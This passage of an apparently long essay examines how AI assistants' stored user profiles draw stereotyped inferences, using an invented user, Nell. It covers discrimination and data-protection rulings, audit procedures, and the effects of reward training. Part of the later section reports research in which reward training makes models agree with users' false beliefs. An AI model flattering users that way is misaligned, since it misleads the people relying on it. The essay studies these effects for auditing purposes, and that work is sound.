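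The ruling is striking because the employer had no obvious alternative. It could not ask employees when they would die, whereas an assistant can ask Nell how much detail she wants. A woman who died soon after retiring had paid extra for years she never lived, and the Court would not allow that charge even though women do live longer on average.

The European Union's Court of Justice reached a similar result in the *Test-Achats* case in March 2011. An EU directive required insurers to charge men and women the same, but let member states make an exception where accurate statistics showed that sex was a decisive factor in the risk. A Belgian consumer association challenged the exception. The court struck it down, with effect from December 2012, because it could last indefinitely and so worked against the directive's aim of equal treatment. This reasoning is narrower than in *Manhart* because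 it depends on the directive's aim. The ruling also cost some women money, because many insurers had charged young women less than young men for car insurance.

In both cases the court chose equal treatment of individuals over accurate pricing for each group, a conflict that Phelps, and later Aigner and Cain, had argued about. Neither ruling covers much of what an assistant does, because pensions and insurance premiums involve direct payments and an explicit use of sex. Shin explains that American discrimination law restricts generalisations only about listed traits, such as race, religion and sex. An employer could reject every supporter of a particular sports team without breaking that law, and a system that infers a preference from knitting doesn't use a listed trait either. Some laws also restrict neutral rules that disadvantage one group, but Hellman notes that American law does so only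 in certain contexts and that other countries go further.

Starr (2023) argues in *Statistical Discrimination* that the Supreme Court has repeatedly rejected group statistics as an excuse for discrimination, yet courts and lawyers ignore or even welcome practices that rely on such statistics. Her examples include diagnostic formulas that make it harder for black patients to get care than for other patients with the same symptoms.

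European data protection law deals more directly with exposure. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing certain sensitive data, including data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. In Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the Court of Justice considered whether this protection extends to facts that others can only infer. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required some officials to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. Some declarations named a spouse or partner. The court held that publishing the name counts as processing sensitive data, because a reader could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it.

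Two later rulings broadened the protection. In July 2023, in a case about Meta, the court said the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. In October 2024, it held that an online order for pharmacy medicines is health data even if the medicines are only probably for the customer. A note that Nell is pregnant would therefore count as health data in the EU, and a mistaken note very likely would too. "The user is a woman" would not count as sensitive, because sex and age aren't on the GDPR's list. The ordinary rules on personal data would still apply, including the right to have errors corrected.

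It is less clear how far this reasoning goes. Almost any long chat history would let someone deduce something about the user's health or beliefs, so a strict reading could make the whole history sensitive. The law is also under revision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that includes a limited exception for sensitive data that remain in AI systems despite efforts to remove them. How these rulings apply may depend on which amendments have become law.

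### What makes an inference easier to defend?

Low stakes do the most to justify guessing about a user. When a wrong guess wastes only a few seconds of the user's time, even a mediocre guess can be better than asking, and most moral objections to guessing are somewhat weaker. When a mistake could affect someone's health, income or safety, the assistant should ask or give an answer that doesn't depend on a guess. For example, it could state a medicine's dose for each age group instead of guessing the user's age.

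Relevance also matters, and it comes in degrees. Nell's sex is more relevant to many medical questions than to a Python error. Most participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study also cared whether their information was used for the reason they had shared it. One had brainstormed about acting for a university course and objected when the tool listed acting as a personal interest.

A mistake does less harm when the user can easily correct it. Suppose an error does 10 units of harm if Nell has to work out for herself why the answer didn't help, but only 2 if the answer ends with "I've kept this short, and can give the technical details". With the same 65 percent accuracy, the average harm from guessing falls from 3.5 to 0.7, and guessing becomes better than asking. But this works only when the user can see the error and still correct it. It doesn't help when the assistant never mentioned a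 job, or when a secret has already reached someone else.

A correction also has to last. If Nell has to ask for the technical version every time, the same mistake still harms her. Participants wanted to be able to fix wrong inferences, limit who could use the true ones, and let some expire when the task was over.

Finally, it matters whether the errors keep falling on the same people. Developers need to track individual users to find out, because an assistant's overall accuracy doesn't show it. They can count how many users get a wrong guess in most of their conversations, then check whether those users have something in common. If the assistant guesses that Nell wants a short reply because most people do, it will sometimes be wrong, but her next message can change the guess. The stored note that she wants simple explanations will be wrong every time she asks about Python, and the same is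 likely to happen to other experienced women who use the assistant.

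## How can group-based inferences be detected in a written user profile?

The sentence "She wants simple explanations" would look the same in Nell's profile whether the system had learned it from her behaviour or assumed it because it took her for a woman. To find out where it came from, someone has to compare the profile with her conversations, with other profiles or with what she says later. One procedure combines five such comparisons:

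1. Claim audit: split the profile into separate claims, and mark each one as stated by the user, supported by the user's behaviour, or unsupported.
2. Cue swap: change one demographic cue in the history, generate the profile again and compare the claims.
3. Group prediction: train a classifier to guess users' groups from their profiles.
4. Regression: for users whose true preferences are known, measure how much weight the profiles give to those preferences and how much to the group average.
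5. Correction test: have the user state a preference directly, and check whether it replaces the inference.

Researchers have published versions of every step except the regression, which follows from the weighting formula for shrinkage. Some of these studies tested advice or medical summaries, not user profiles. The combination of steps is new, so nobody knows how often the procedure goes wrong. Nell's results are invented. She could do the claim audit and the correction test herself, but the other steps need many profiles, so they suit developers, or researchers with test accounts.

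### Checking each claim

A single sentence can mix good evidence with a guess, so the audit starts by taking sentences apart. Nell's short profile contains at least five claims:

| Claim | Evidence in her two conversations | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| She is a woman | Only the topic of knitting | Unsupported |
| She knits | She asked how to adjust a pattern | Supported by behaviour |
| She writes Python | She pasted in an error and asked about its cause | Supported by behaviour |
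| She writes only "some" Python | One error, which an expert could also get | Unsupported |
| She wants simple explanations | None | Unsupported |

Nell stated none of the five. The word "some" is easy to overlook, but it implies that she has little experience.

An auditor can use a finer scale, such as the one in *GraphProfiler* (2026), which infers sensitive attributes from people's texts. That scale separates direct disclosure, concrete clues such as a named institution, weak cues that support a claim only in combination, and no meaningful support. It also allows a verdict of "partial" when the texts support only a weaker version of a claim, as Nell's question supports "probably knits" better than "knits". Running the same audit on randomly chosen texts helps check the auditor, which is too lenient if it finds support in those texts nearly as often as in the cited ones.

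A claim can cite evidence and still be unsupported. The extraction process for *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long-running real conversations, produced 7,176 candidate claims about the participants and rejected 37 percent of them for missing, irrelevant or unreliable evidence. All but one of the 3,580 claims in the final set cited some evidence. A later audit covered 3,378 of these and found 455 (about 13 percent) unsupported.

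Failure rates also depend on what the model has to write. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 language models three facts about each of 150 invented users, then set them tasks such as choosing a birthday gift. A separate model classified the claims they made about the users. On average, 26 percent restated the facts, 10.5 percent were stereotypes, 31 percent were fabrications with no basis, and the rest were reasonable one-step inferences. But some tasks almost required the models to invent details. Stereotypes and fabrications made up 58 percent of the claims when the user asked the model to describe their home, and 27 percent when it had to pick a gift. When the researchers asked the models only to list what they could infer, the classifying model rejected under 5 percent of the claims.

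Real stored notes look better grounded than the overall averages. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users who donated their data, and found that 84 percent were directly grounded in what the user wrote. ChatGPT created 96 percent of the entries without any detectable request to remember something. These entries came from a tool that saved notes during a chat, so the result may not hold for the background process that OpenAI described in June 2026.

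Many of the unsupported claims an audit finds may have nothing to do with the user's group. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, fabrications were three times as common as stereotypes. The audit also wrongly flags a claim when evidence for it exists but the auditor can't see it, perhaps because Nell chose "brief answers" in a settings menu.

Checking whether each inference seems reasonable misses stereotypes that pass for common sense. For example, Sun and colleagues consider it reasonable to infer that a user "might be a night owl" after staying up until 4 a.m. to watch an anime series. One late night is weak evidence of a habit, and an auditor who accepts it might also accept that someone with a broken program wants things kept simple. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 90 percent of 400 claims, but they may have agreed on some because they shared the same assumptions.

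A profile should be audited by a different model from the one that wrote it. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, classified 13 percent of its own claims as stereotypes or fabrications, while the independent judge put the figure at 49 percent. Kimi K2.5 classified 58 percent of its own claims this way, compared with the judge's 43 percent. Most models were still fairly good at identifying which of their own responses contained the most unsupported claims, so self-audits could help decide what to check first.

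### Changing one cue

The claim audit leaves three suspicious claims about Nell, and the cue swap tests whether her apparent gender causes them. A tester could change the name on her account to Neil, leave both conversations as they are and generate the profile again. A language model can write a different profile each time from the same history, so one pair of profiles is weak evidence. Repeating the swap on Nell's history shows how the name affects her profile, but the tester needs many different histories to learn how it affects users in general.

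The number of profiles needed for each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of profiles that contain the claim in the two versions. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. To detect a rise from 10 to 15 percent, the tester needs 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 profiles per version. A rise from 10 to 30 percent would need only about 60, and one from 10 to 12 percent about 3,800.

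Using the same histories in both versions can reduce these numbers. If swapping the name adds the claim for 7 percent of the histories and removes it for 2 percent, about 280 histories are enough. Testing many claims increases the number needed. With 20 claims and a 5 percent threshold, the tester should expect about one false alarm even if the name has no effect. A threshold strict enough to prevent this raises the number needed from 680 to about 1,300.

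Suppose the tester generates 680 profiles with a woman's name and 680 with a man's, using different histories, and "wants simple explanations" appears in 102 (15 percent) of the first group and 68 (10 percent) of the second. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.5 to 8.5, so the name affects how often the claim appears. If a woman's name sometimes adds the claim but never removes it, the name accounts for about a third of the claims in the first group, and the rest would have appeared with a man's name too. The test can therefore show that the system relies on gender, but not whether it did so for Nell.

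The result may also depend on which cue the tester changes, as two studies from January 2026 found for advice. Tonneau and colleagues, who found different average gaps for names, dialect, labels and conversations, sent 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice to three models. At least two cues had clearly opposite effects in eight of the nine combinations of model and subject for race, and in eight of nine for gender. A tester who used a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about which group did better in 32 percent of cases for race and 23 percent for gender. The majority isn't necessarily right, so these figures measure disagreement between cues, not error.

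Tonneau and colleagues found that the kind of cue mattered more than the user's group. They compared the model's answers with each cue to its answers without one. The resulting changes for Black and White users had a correlation of about 0.98 when the kind of cue was the same, whereas the changes for users of the same race had a correlation of about 0.66 across different kinds of cue.

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six cues across seven models. They looked for differences by age, gender and ethnicity on eight tasks, which makes 24 combinations:

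| Cue | Combinations with a significant difference between groups |
|---|---|
| Name in the developer's instructions | 1 of 24 |
| Real conversation history | 9 of 24 |
| Group stated in the user's message | 20 of 24 |

Real histories made a difference in nine cases, and in only two of those did any other cue produce exactly the same pattern. An explicit label therefore seems likely to overstate how much a system relies on gender in ordinary use, and a name may understate it. Real histories are the most natural cue, but Weeber and colleagues used only five per group and didn't control for topic, which could explain some of the nine differences.

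A cue can change a model's output even when the model makes no guess about the user. Tonneau and colleagues asked three models to infer each user's race. OLMo 2, an open model, never identified anyone as Black from African American English, yet its answers changed the most when users wrote in that dialect. Dialect also changes how simple or formal a message looks, which could explain the difference. A tester who concluded that OLMo 2 had guessed the user's race would be wrong, although speakers of the dialect would still get different answers.

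For Nell, a tester should therefore try several swaps: the name on the account, an added "as a man" or "as a woman", and a different hobby. The new hobby should reveal about as little about programming as knitting does. Fishing would be a better choice than building radios, which is some evidence of technical interest and so may well lead to a profile that calls for more technical explanations. The tester should also swap Nell for another woman's name, because if that changes the claims just as much, the cause isn't gender.

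The cue swap can miss an effect when another cue to the same group remains in the profile. A model that inferred from Nell's knitting that she is a woman may still do so after her name is changed to Neil. The swap also misses a stereotype that the model applies to everyone. If the model assumes that all its users are beginners, Nell gets the same wrong explanation under either name.

A similar comparison can show whether a claim affects Nell's answers. *ConMem* (2026) compares an answer written with a stored memory to one written without it. An auditor then decides whether any change was useful, unnecessary or risky. Risky changes include unsupported and over-generalised uses of a memory. If deleting "wants simple explanations" doesn't change Nell's Python answer, the claim may be unfair but has done her little harm so far.

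### Predicting the group from the profile

If a classifier can guess users' gender from their profiles, the profiles contain information about gender. This does not prove that the system stereotyped its users, because their histories may already have revealed their gender. If a user mentions being pregnant, for example, almost anyone could guess her sex from her profile, and the profile may be accurate.

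A summary can't contain more information about a user's true group than the material it came from. In information theory, this is the data-processing inequality:

I(group; profile) ≤ I(group; history)

Here, I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The rule applies when the system writes the profile from the history alone. If it also reads the account name, the name counts as part of the source. General information about people can help the model interpret the history, but it can't supply facts about this user that the history doesn't contain.

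Suppose 80 percent of the people who ask about knitting are women. From a profile that reads "knits", a classifier can guess "woman" and be right 80 percent of the time. If the system replaces "knits" with "is a woman" in all these profiles, the classifier is still right 80 percent of the time. The first version is accurate and the second is wrong about every man who knits, yet the classifier does equally well on both. (In practice, a weak classifier may do better on a profile than on the full history, because a short text that states a guess is easier to use than a long one that only implies it.)

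It helps to compare the profile with text that people wrote from similar material. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) had a language model summarise hospital stays from clinical notes, then trained a classifier to predict from a summary which of five racial groups the hospital had recorded for the patient. The groups were equally common in the test, so random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The classifier was right about 31 percent of the time with summaries from an ordinary model and 30 percent with summaries written by clinicians.

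The model therefore doesn't seem to have added much information about race beyond what clinicians normally include. The summaries may still not be neutral, because clinicians can stereotype patients too, and the same accuracy could come from different clues. Some of those clues may be medically important.

Liu and colleagues also trained the model so that one of its internal vectors no longer revealed race. A classifier predicting race from that vector was right 20.3 percent of the time, almost exactly chance, but one using the finished summaries was still right 30 percent of the time. Testers who have only checked a model's internal state, for example with linear probes, should therefore also check the written profile.

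For Nell's assistant, this test would be most informative if it used only the claims that failed the audit. If a classifier can still guess users' gender from "wants simple explanations" after "knits" and similar facts are removed, the unsupported claims differ between women and men. The auditor may have overlooked real evidence for those claims, so this result would justify running a cue swap but wouldn't prove a stereotype.

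A classifier's failure to predict users' groups from their profiles is also weak evidence that the profiles contain no group-based inferences. If every profile contains "wants simple explanations", that claim can't help a classifier tell groups apart, even if the model inferred it from gender for women and from age for men. A small sample or a poor classifier could hide a real pattern too.

### Comparing profiles with true preferences

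The regression tests whether the profiles give group averages too much weight. The tester needs a group of users who have said how much technical detail they want on the 0 to 100 scale. Someone who can't see the users' groups then reads each profile, with words such as "woman" removed, and rates how much detail it implies. The tester fits

profile's estimate = a + b × true preference + c × group mean + error.

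If the profiles combine evidence and averages in the best way, b equals w and c equals 1 − w, where w is the weight that the shrinkage formula gives to individual evidence. After sixteen interactions in the earlier example, w was 0.8, so c should be about 0.2. The two weights together show what kind of mistake the system makes:

| System after sixteen interactions | Weight on true preference (b) | Weight on group mean (c) | Estimated gap between groups (real gap: 20) | Average estimate for users like Nell, who want 70 |
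|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the group correctly | 0.80 | 0.20 | 20 | 64 |
| Neglects individual evidence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 20 | 55 |
| Exaggerates the group difference | 0.80 | 0.50 | 26 | 61 |
| Ignores the group | 0.85 | 0 | 17 | 67 |

The second and third systems both give the group mean a weight of 0.5, but they need different remedies. The second should give more weight to users' behavior, while the third needs a more accurate estimate of how much the groups differ. The homogenization rate that Zhong and colleagues used can't distinguish between these two problems.

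With the noise in this example, about 200 users in each group would be enough to distinguish a weight of 0.3 from the correct 0.2. The tester also has to know w, which means estimating how noisy users' behaviour is, for example by splitting each history in half and checking how closely the halves agree.

Errors in the "true" preferences can make a profile seem to rely much more on the group mean than it does. People answer surveys carelessly or want something different the following week. Suppose their stated preferences differ from their real ones by random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. Even a perfect system would then seem to give the group mean a weight of 0.45 instead of 0.2. The regression doesn't include the part of each real preference that the survey missed, so it attributes some of the profile's accuracy to the group. Asking each user several times and averaging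 the answers reduces the problem.

The regression can also miss errors that cancel out. If the system ignores the group in half of the profiles and relies on it far too much in the other half, the average weight may look right. If the system stereotypes knitters, a regression on gender detects only the part of the effect that differs between women and men.

When no one has measured users' true preferences, a tester can at least ask users whether they recognise themselves in their profiles. Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025) did this in *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* with 64 employees of the music streaming service Deezer. Three language models each wrote four profiles of every participant from up to a year of listening data. Participants rated these 12 profiles, mixed with five profiles of other people, from 1 to 7 for how well they matched their own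 taste. Subtracting the typical rating for other people's profiles corrects for participants who like any description.

Participants generally recognised their own taste in their profiles, but some kinds of music led to better profiles than others. With all three models, more rap in the listening data lowered the ratings and more metal raised them, even after Sguerra and colleagues allowed for age, usual tastes and how varied the person's listening was. Poor information about the tracks may explain some of this. But the models produced different results from the same information for some other genres, so the models probably contribute too.

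Women rated their profiles slightly lower than men did, by 0.07 to 0.16 standard deviations depending on the model. The study had only 23 women and 40 men. With one average rating per person, a gap would have had to be about 0.7 standard deviations for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

Users' ratings of how well they recognise themselves in a profile don't reliably measure its accuracy. For two of the models, profiles with higher ratings led to slightly better recommendations, but for the third there was no such link. Some people preferred profiles that named their favourite artists, which the prompt had discouraged, and others may have liked how a profile was written. Low ratings for rap listeners also don't show that a model stereotyped them. To test for that, someone would have to audit the claims in those profiles,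 or change a cue such as the listener's name while keeping the tracks the same.

### Correcting the profile

In the last test, Nell writes, "I've programmed in Python for ten years, and I'd like the full technical explanation." The tester then checks whether the old claim disappears from her profile, whether her next Python answer changes, and whether the correction still holds after several unrelated conversations.

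Sun and colleagues ran a small pilot of this kind with two invented users and 12 models. Each model kept a profile and updated it over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of about 18 inferred attributes to 125. The researchers found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because a later message contradicted it. GPT-5.5 inferred an "urban professional lifestyle" in the second round. In the seventh, the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time, but the model kept the inference.

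The models were instructed to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, and a message about a trip to the city is arguably not a direct contradiction. Nell's message would be a harder test because it directly contradicts "wants simple explanations". The pilot had only two users, so it shows that outdated inferences can remain in a profile, but not how often they do.

A claim can also disappear for reasons unrelated to the user's correction. GPT-5.4-nano dropped about 82 percent of its entries from one round to the next, so it would probably lose "wants simple explanations" whatever Nell wrote, and it might lose her correction just as quickly. The tester should therefore run a second copy of the conversation with an unrelated message in place of the correction. If the claim disappears there too, the correction didn't cause it.

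The test gives a false alarm if the old claim stays in the profile as a record but the system follows the new one. It can also give one if a request is temporary rather than a lasting preference. If Nell writes "give me the technical version this time", the system may be right to leave her profile unchanged. Checking only the profile's text can miss an inference that still affects the system's answers. "Wants simple explanations" may be gone while "woman" and "some Python" remain and lead to the same simple answer, or the system may draw on memories that it doesn't show her.

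### Telling the model not to stereotype

Once a test finds a group-based inference, the easiest remedy is an instruction in the prompt. *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro, 2026) tested three such instructions on three small models that recommended jobs and news. Each prompt listed ten items from a person's history. The researchers replaced "this user" with "her", "him" or "them", or with a role that suggests an age, such as "a college student", and measured how much the recommendations changed.

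In the best case, an instruction to reflect on possible biases reduced the differences between age groups in job recommendations by 74 percent. But such instructions sometimes increased differences. With Gemma 2, all three instructions roughly tripled the initially small differences between pronouns in job recommendations.

The 74 percent is also easy to misread. Rotar and colleagues first measured how similar each group's recommendations were to those for "this user", then how much that similarity varied between groups. Suppose the similarities for three groups are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and an instruction lowers them all to 0.3. The groups would then look equal on this measure, but each would get recommendations very different from those for a user with no label. Something like this happened with news, where the differences between age groups were close to zero because mentioning any age changed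 nearly all the recommendations.

An instruction to ignore an attribute can also make a model focus on it. When a fairness instruction named the attribute and the prompt contained "her", the models recommended a disproportionate amount of news about women, such as women's sports and achievements. In Liu and colleagues' study, a request for demographic neutrality led the model to use terms such as "race" or "racial identity" in 46 percent of its hospital summaries. A classifier could still recover patients' race from the model's internal vectors.

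A developer who adds such an instruction to Nell's assistant should therefore repeat the cue swap and read some of the new profiles. They might replace "She wants simple explanations" with "She is interested in women in technology", which her conversations support no better.

Sun and colleagues suggest recording whether each claim was stated by the user, inferred with a link to the evidence, or generated without evidence. The system could then treat inferences without a link as guesses to check with the user. In Nell's profile, "She wants simple explanations" would have no link unless the model cited the Python error, which it might. Someone would still have to open that link and decide whether the error is evidence of how Nell likes things explained.

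## Does training for reward make group-based inferences stronger?

The company behind Nell's assistant might use reward training to improve the model that writes its user profiles, as PLUS and POPI do. Both methods reward accurate predictions, whether these come from evidence about Nell or from a group average. If including "she is a woman" in a profile improves the predictions, training will tend to make that claim more common. The size of the increase depends on how much accuracy the claim adds beyond the other evidence and how far training moves the model from its starting version.

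### What a group claim adds

Imagine two equally large groups of users. In the first, 65 percent prefer response A to response B, and in the second, 35 percent do. With no information about a user, the best estimate of the chance that they prefer A is 50 percent. A profile that correctly names their group changes that estimate to 65 or 35 percent.

The reward in PLUS is the logarithm of the probability given to the user's actual choice, so for a user in the first group, naming the group changes it by

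ln(0.65 / 0.5) = +0.26 if the user picks A, and ln(0.35 / 0.5) = −0.36 if the user picks B.

Since 65 percent pick A, the average gain is about 0.046 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). This is small compared with how much the gain varies between users, but training can still detect it. If nothing else about the profiles varied, about 170 comparisons would be enough for the average gain to exceed twice its standard error. The PRISM training set that Nam and colleagues used for PLUS has 20,000 comparisons.

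The system usually has to guess the group. If its guess is right 75 percent of the time, the best prediction is 57.5 or 42.5 percent, depending on the group guessed, and the gain falls to 0.011. The gain also falls quickly as the groups become more alike, because it is roughly half the square of the difference between them. A 10-point difference in preference gives a gain of 0.005, about a ninth of the gain from a 30-point difference.

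### How training multiplies a small gain

As with answers, the effect of training on a profile depends on β, the strength of the KL penalty. In the ideal case, and if the claim adds the same gain whatever else the profile contains,

odds of making the claim after training = odds before × e^(gain / β).

If 10 percent of profiles make the claim before training, the formula gives these percentages afterwards:

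| | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct group, 30-point difference | 22 | 52 | 91 |
| Guess that is right 75 percent of the time, 30-point difference | 12 | 16 | 26 |
| Correct group, 10-point difference | 11 | 12 | 15 |

Nam and colleagues set the penalty to 0.01 or 0.001, and the weaker setting worked better on PRISM. But real training stops well short of the ideal result, so the table is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size. The result also depends on the starting share. PLUS summaries mostly describe the style of answer a user likes, so perhaps few mention a group. If only 1 percent made a correct group claim before training, that share would rise to 2.5 percent at β = 0.05 and 9 percent at β = 0.02.

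Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual form of reward training.) They were interested in answers that agree with a user's false belief, but their theorem covers any feature that a model's output can have or lack:

change in the feature's share = covariance of the feature with e^(reward / β) ÷ average of e^(reward / β).

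The covariance and the average are over the outputs that the untrained model would produce for the same input. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the penalty.) When the penalty is strong, the change is approximately

share × (1 − share) × (average reward with the feature − average reward without it) / β.

A claim can covary with higher reward without causing it. Profiles that call Nell a woman may also tend to be more specific and mention her Python error. Training would then favour "woman" along with the useful detail, even if her sex had nothing to do with her choices.

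A weak penalty can also reverse the direction of the change. Suppose a group claim lowers the reward by 0.02 in nine out of ten of the profiles that contain it and raises it by 0.1 in the rest. The claim lowers the reward on average, and at β = 0.2 the share of profiles containing it falls slightly, from 10 to 9.8 percent. At β = 0.02 the share rises to 63 percent, because the exponential gives so much weight to the few profiles with very high rewards.

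Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement got the higher average score on 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Generating more responses and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. A model that had been through reinforcement learning also agreed with users' mistakes more often than its earlier version did, consistent with the increase in sycophancy that PRISM-X found.

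Reward training strengthens only the bad habits that the reward favours. Before training starts, a developer can check whether the reward favours a given habit. For profiles, that would mean writing each one with and without the group claim and comparing the rewards.

### From a 30-point difference to a 100-point difference

Reward training can also widen the gap between the answers different groups get, even when the assistant's beliefs about those groups are exactly right. The profiles don't have to change for this to happen.

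Suppose an assistant knows which of the same two groups each user belongs to and nothing else. The rewards that fit these preferences are higher for A by ln(0.65 / 0.35), or about 0.62, in the first group, and higher for B by the same amount in the second. If the assistant starts out equally likely to give either response, training with β = 1 leads it to give A to 65 percent of the first group and 35 percent of the second. The difference in treatment is then 30 percentage points, the same as the difference in preference. The difference in treatment grows to 55 points at β = 0.5 and to more than 99 at β = 0.1. As β approaches 0, the assistant comes to give A to everyone in the first group and B to everyone in the second.

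This is the best policy on average for an assistant that knows only the user's group. It gives 65 percent of users the response they prefer, while choosing between A and B at random, in proportion to each group's preferences, would satisfy only 54.5 percent. But the other 35 percent of each group get the wrong response every time. If Nell is one of them, she never sees the technical explanation she prefers.

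To solve this problem, the assistant would have to learn something about the individual or sometimes offer the less popular response. A more accurate estimate of the group average wouldn't solve it.

### Why training could have the opposite effect

A group claim is useful to a summarizer only while better evidence is missing. Suppose each of a user's earlier messages contains an independent hint about which response they prefer, and each hint is right 80 percent of the time. Knowing the user's group then adds less and less:

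| Hints about the user | Gain from naming the correct group (nats) | Profiles with the claim at β = 0.05 (percent) | At β = 0.02 (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.046 | 22 | 52 |
| 1 | 0.029 | 17 | 33 |
| 5 | 0.009 | 12 | 15 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 10 | 11 |

After ten hints there is almost nothing to gain. This is reassuring for long-standing users, but researchers tend to train summarizers on short histories. Nam and colleagues gave theirs three past examples per PRISM user, and Chen and colleagues used four or eight labelled pairs for POPI on three of their four datasets. A model that learned in training to rely on group claims might keep doing so when it has a hundred conversations to read.

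The logarithm also discourages overconfidence. If the reward model treats a guess that is right 75 percent of the time as certain, it predicts 65 percent where 57.5 percent would be correct, and the gain disappears. If the guess is right only 60 percent of the time, the same error lowers the average reward by 0.029, and at β = 0.05 the share of profiles with the claim drops from 10 to about 6 percent. Language models had similar accuracies when they guessed users' gender from a long history and from a single conversation, respectively.

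This protection is weaker when the reward model trains alongside the summarizer, as it does in PLUS. The reward model can learn that "woman" in a profile only means "probably a woman", and the summarizer then gains the 0.011 for making the claim. But when Nam and colleagues kept the reward model fixed and trained only the summarizer, the system correctly predicted 42 to 53 percent of choices on the dataset of users who value either helpfulness or honesty, compared with about 70 percent when they trained both models together.

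Finally, training may replace a stereotype with a more predictive detail about the user. A profile has limited space, and "wants technical detail about Python" predicts more of Nell's choices than "is a woman" does, if her history supports it. On data like PRISM, where demographic details didn't improve predictions of people's ratings, training would give a summarizer little reward for mentioning them.

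### What training has done to profiles

Tan, Zhai and colleagues (2026) come closest to a before-and-after comparison in *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization*. They trained a small Gemma model to summarise people's purchases or visits, and rewarded summaries that helped to identify the next item. They published profiles of two users from successive stages of training. One user had bought mostly cycling equipment. Before training, this user's profile listed a reflective vest or a pump as possible future purchases. After 200 steps it referred to "both adult and child riders", though there was little evidence of a child, and after 400 steps it no longer mentioned one.

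Tan and colleagues are partly right to conclude that profiles became more selective and better grounded. But the cyclist's profile at 400 steps also mentions an interest in "portable hydration solutions", though nothing in the purchase history involves carrying water. The other user had reviewed places around New York, and their profile at 400 steps lists a church as a sports-related location.

The second user's history contains three churches and several businesses with Latin American names, yet none of the profiles from the first 400 steps mentions a religion or an ethnicity. The profiles at 400 and 600 steps do include a preference for "family-friendly" places. That may be a fair guess about someone who visits playgrounds, but the user never mentioned a family. Two hand-picked users can't show whether such guesses became more common. Tan and colleagues warn that their reward could teach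 a model "predictive shortcuts" and lead it to infer sensitive attributes.

Training made profiles more specific in *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs* (2026) as well. Its system has to list the records that support each description. In one example, the untrained model described a user as an "enthusiastic sports fan", while the trained model identified an interest in watching tennis and baseball. This added detail comes from the user's own behaviour, which should reduce the model's reliance on group averages.

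The POPI results, however, hint that training can lead a model to infer more from demographics. On AlignX, the dataset of forum discussions, training shortened the summaries of users' past choices from an average of 316 tokens to 128, and the summaries of their own writing from 284 to 135. But when the model had only demographic details, its summaries grew from 138 tokens to 188, even though the details themselves took up only 105. These summaries also became slightly more useful, raising an unmodified assistant's accuracy from 57.7 to 60.4 percent. If the extra text described preferences, the model must have inferred them from the user's demographics. But Chen and colleagues don't report what the text contained, and some of it may have been repetition. When they replaced the demographic details with a ready-made list of preferences, training shortened these summaries too.

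Some developers want a model to infer personal attributes. *UserGPT Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model specifically to predict a person's life stage, household, education and location, and reports that it clearly beats leading general-purpose models at this. Such training improves the guesses by design, and may also make them better supported, because it aims to pick up subtle cues in people's records.

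None of these papers counts demographic claims before and after training, and there doesn't seem to be a published study that does. Outsiders can't always fill this gap easily. *Not Yet in the Profile* (2026), which trains a profile writer on what users went on to do, warns that its descriptions could reveal sensitive attributes if someone applied it to private data. The trained model isn't public, although the code is, so anyone counting demographic claims would have to repeat the training.

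### What training has done to stereotypes in general

Better evidence exists about the training that turns a language model into an assistant, though it concerns answers and associations, not profiles. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) tested whether ChatGPT's answers depended on the user's name. It compared answers to the same real requests with a woman's or a man's name stored for the user, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the difference reflected a harmful stereotype. For the models current at the time, GPT-4o found such a difference in fewer than one in 1,000 randomly chosen chats.

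They also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, on 19 tasks picked partly because they showed bias. The rate of harmful gender stereotypes fell on every task, typically to about a fifth of what it had been. The researchers note that other safety measures between the two versions may have contributed to the drop.

Two other results from the same study are relevant to Nell's case. Across tasks, harmful stereotypes were about twice as common when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from the user's custom instructions. And when GPT-4o compared pairs of answers from GPT-4o mini, it judged the answer to the woman's name to be in simpler language 52.1 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The gap is tiny, and people agreed only moderately with GPT-4o about which answers were simpler, but it is the same kind of inference as "she wants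 simple explanations". The before-and-after comparison covered only harmful stereotypes, so it doesn't show whether training widened or narrowed this gap.

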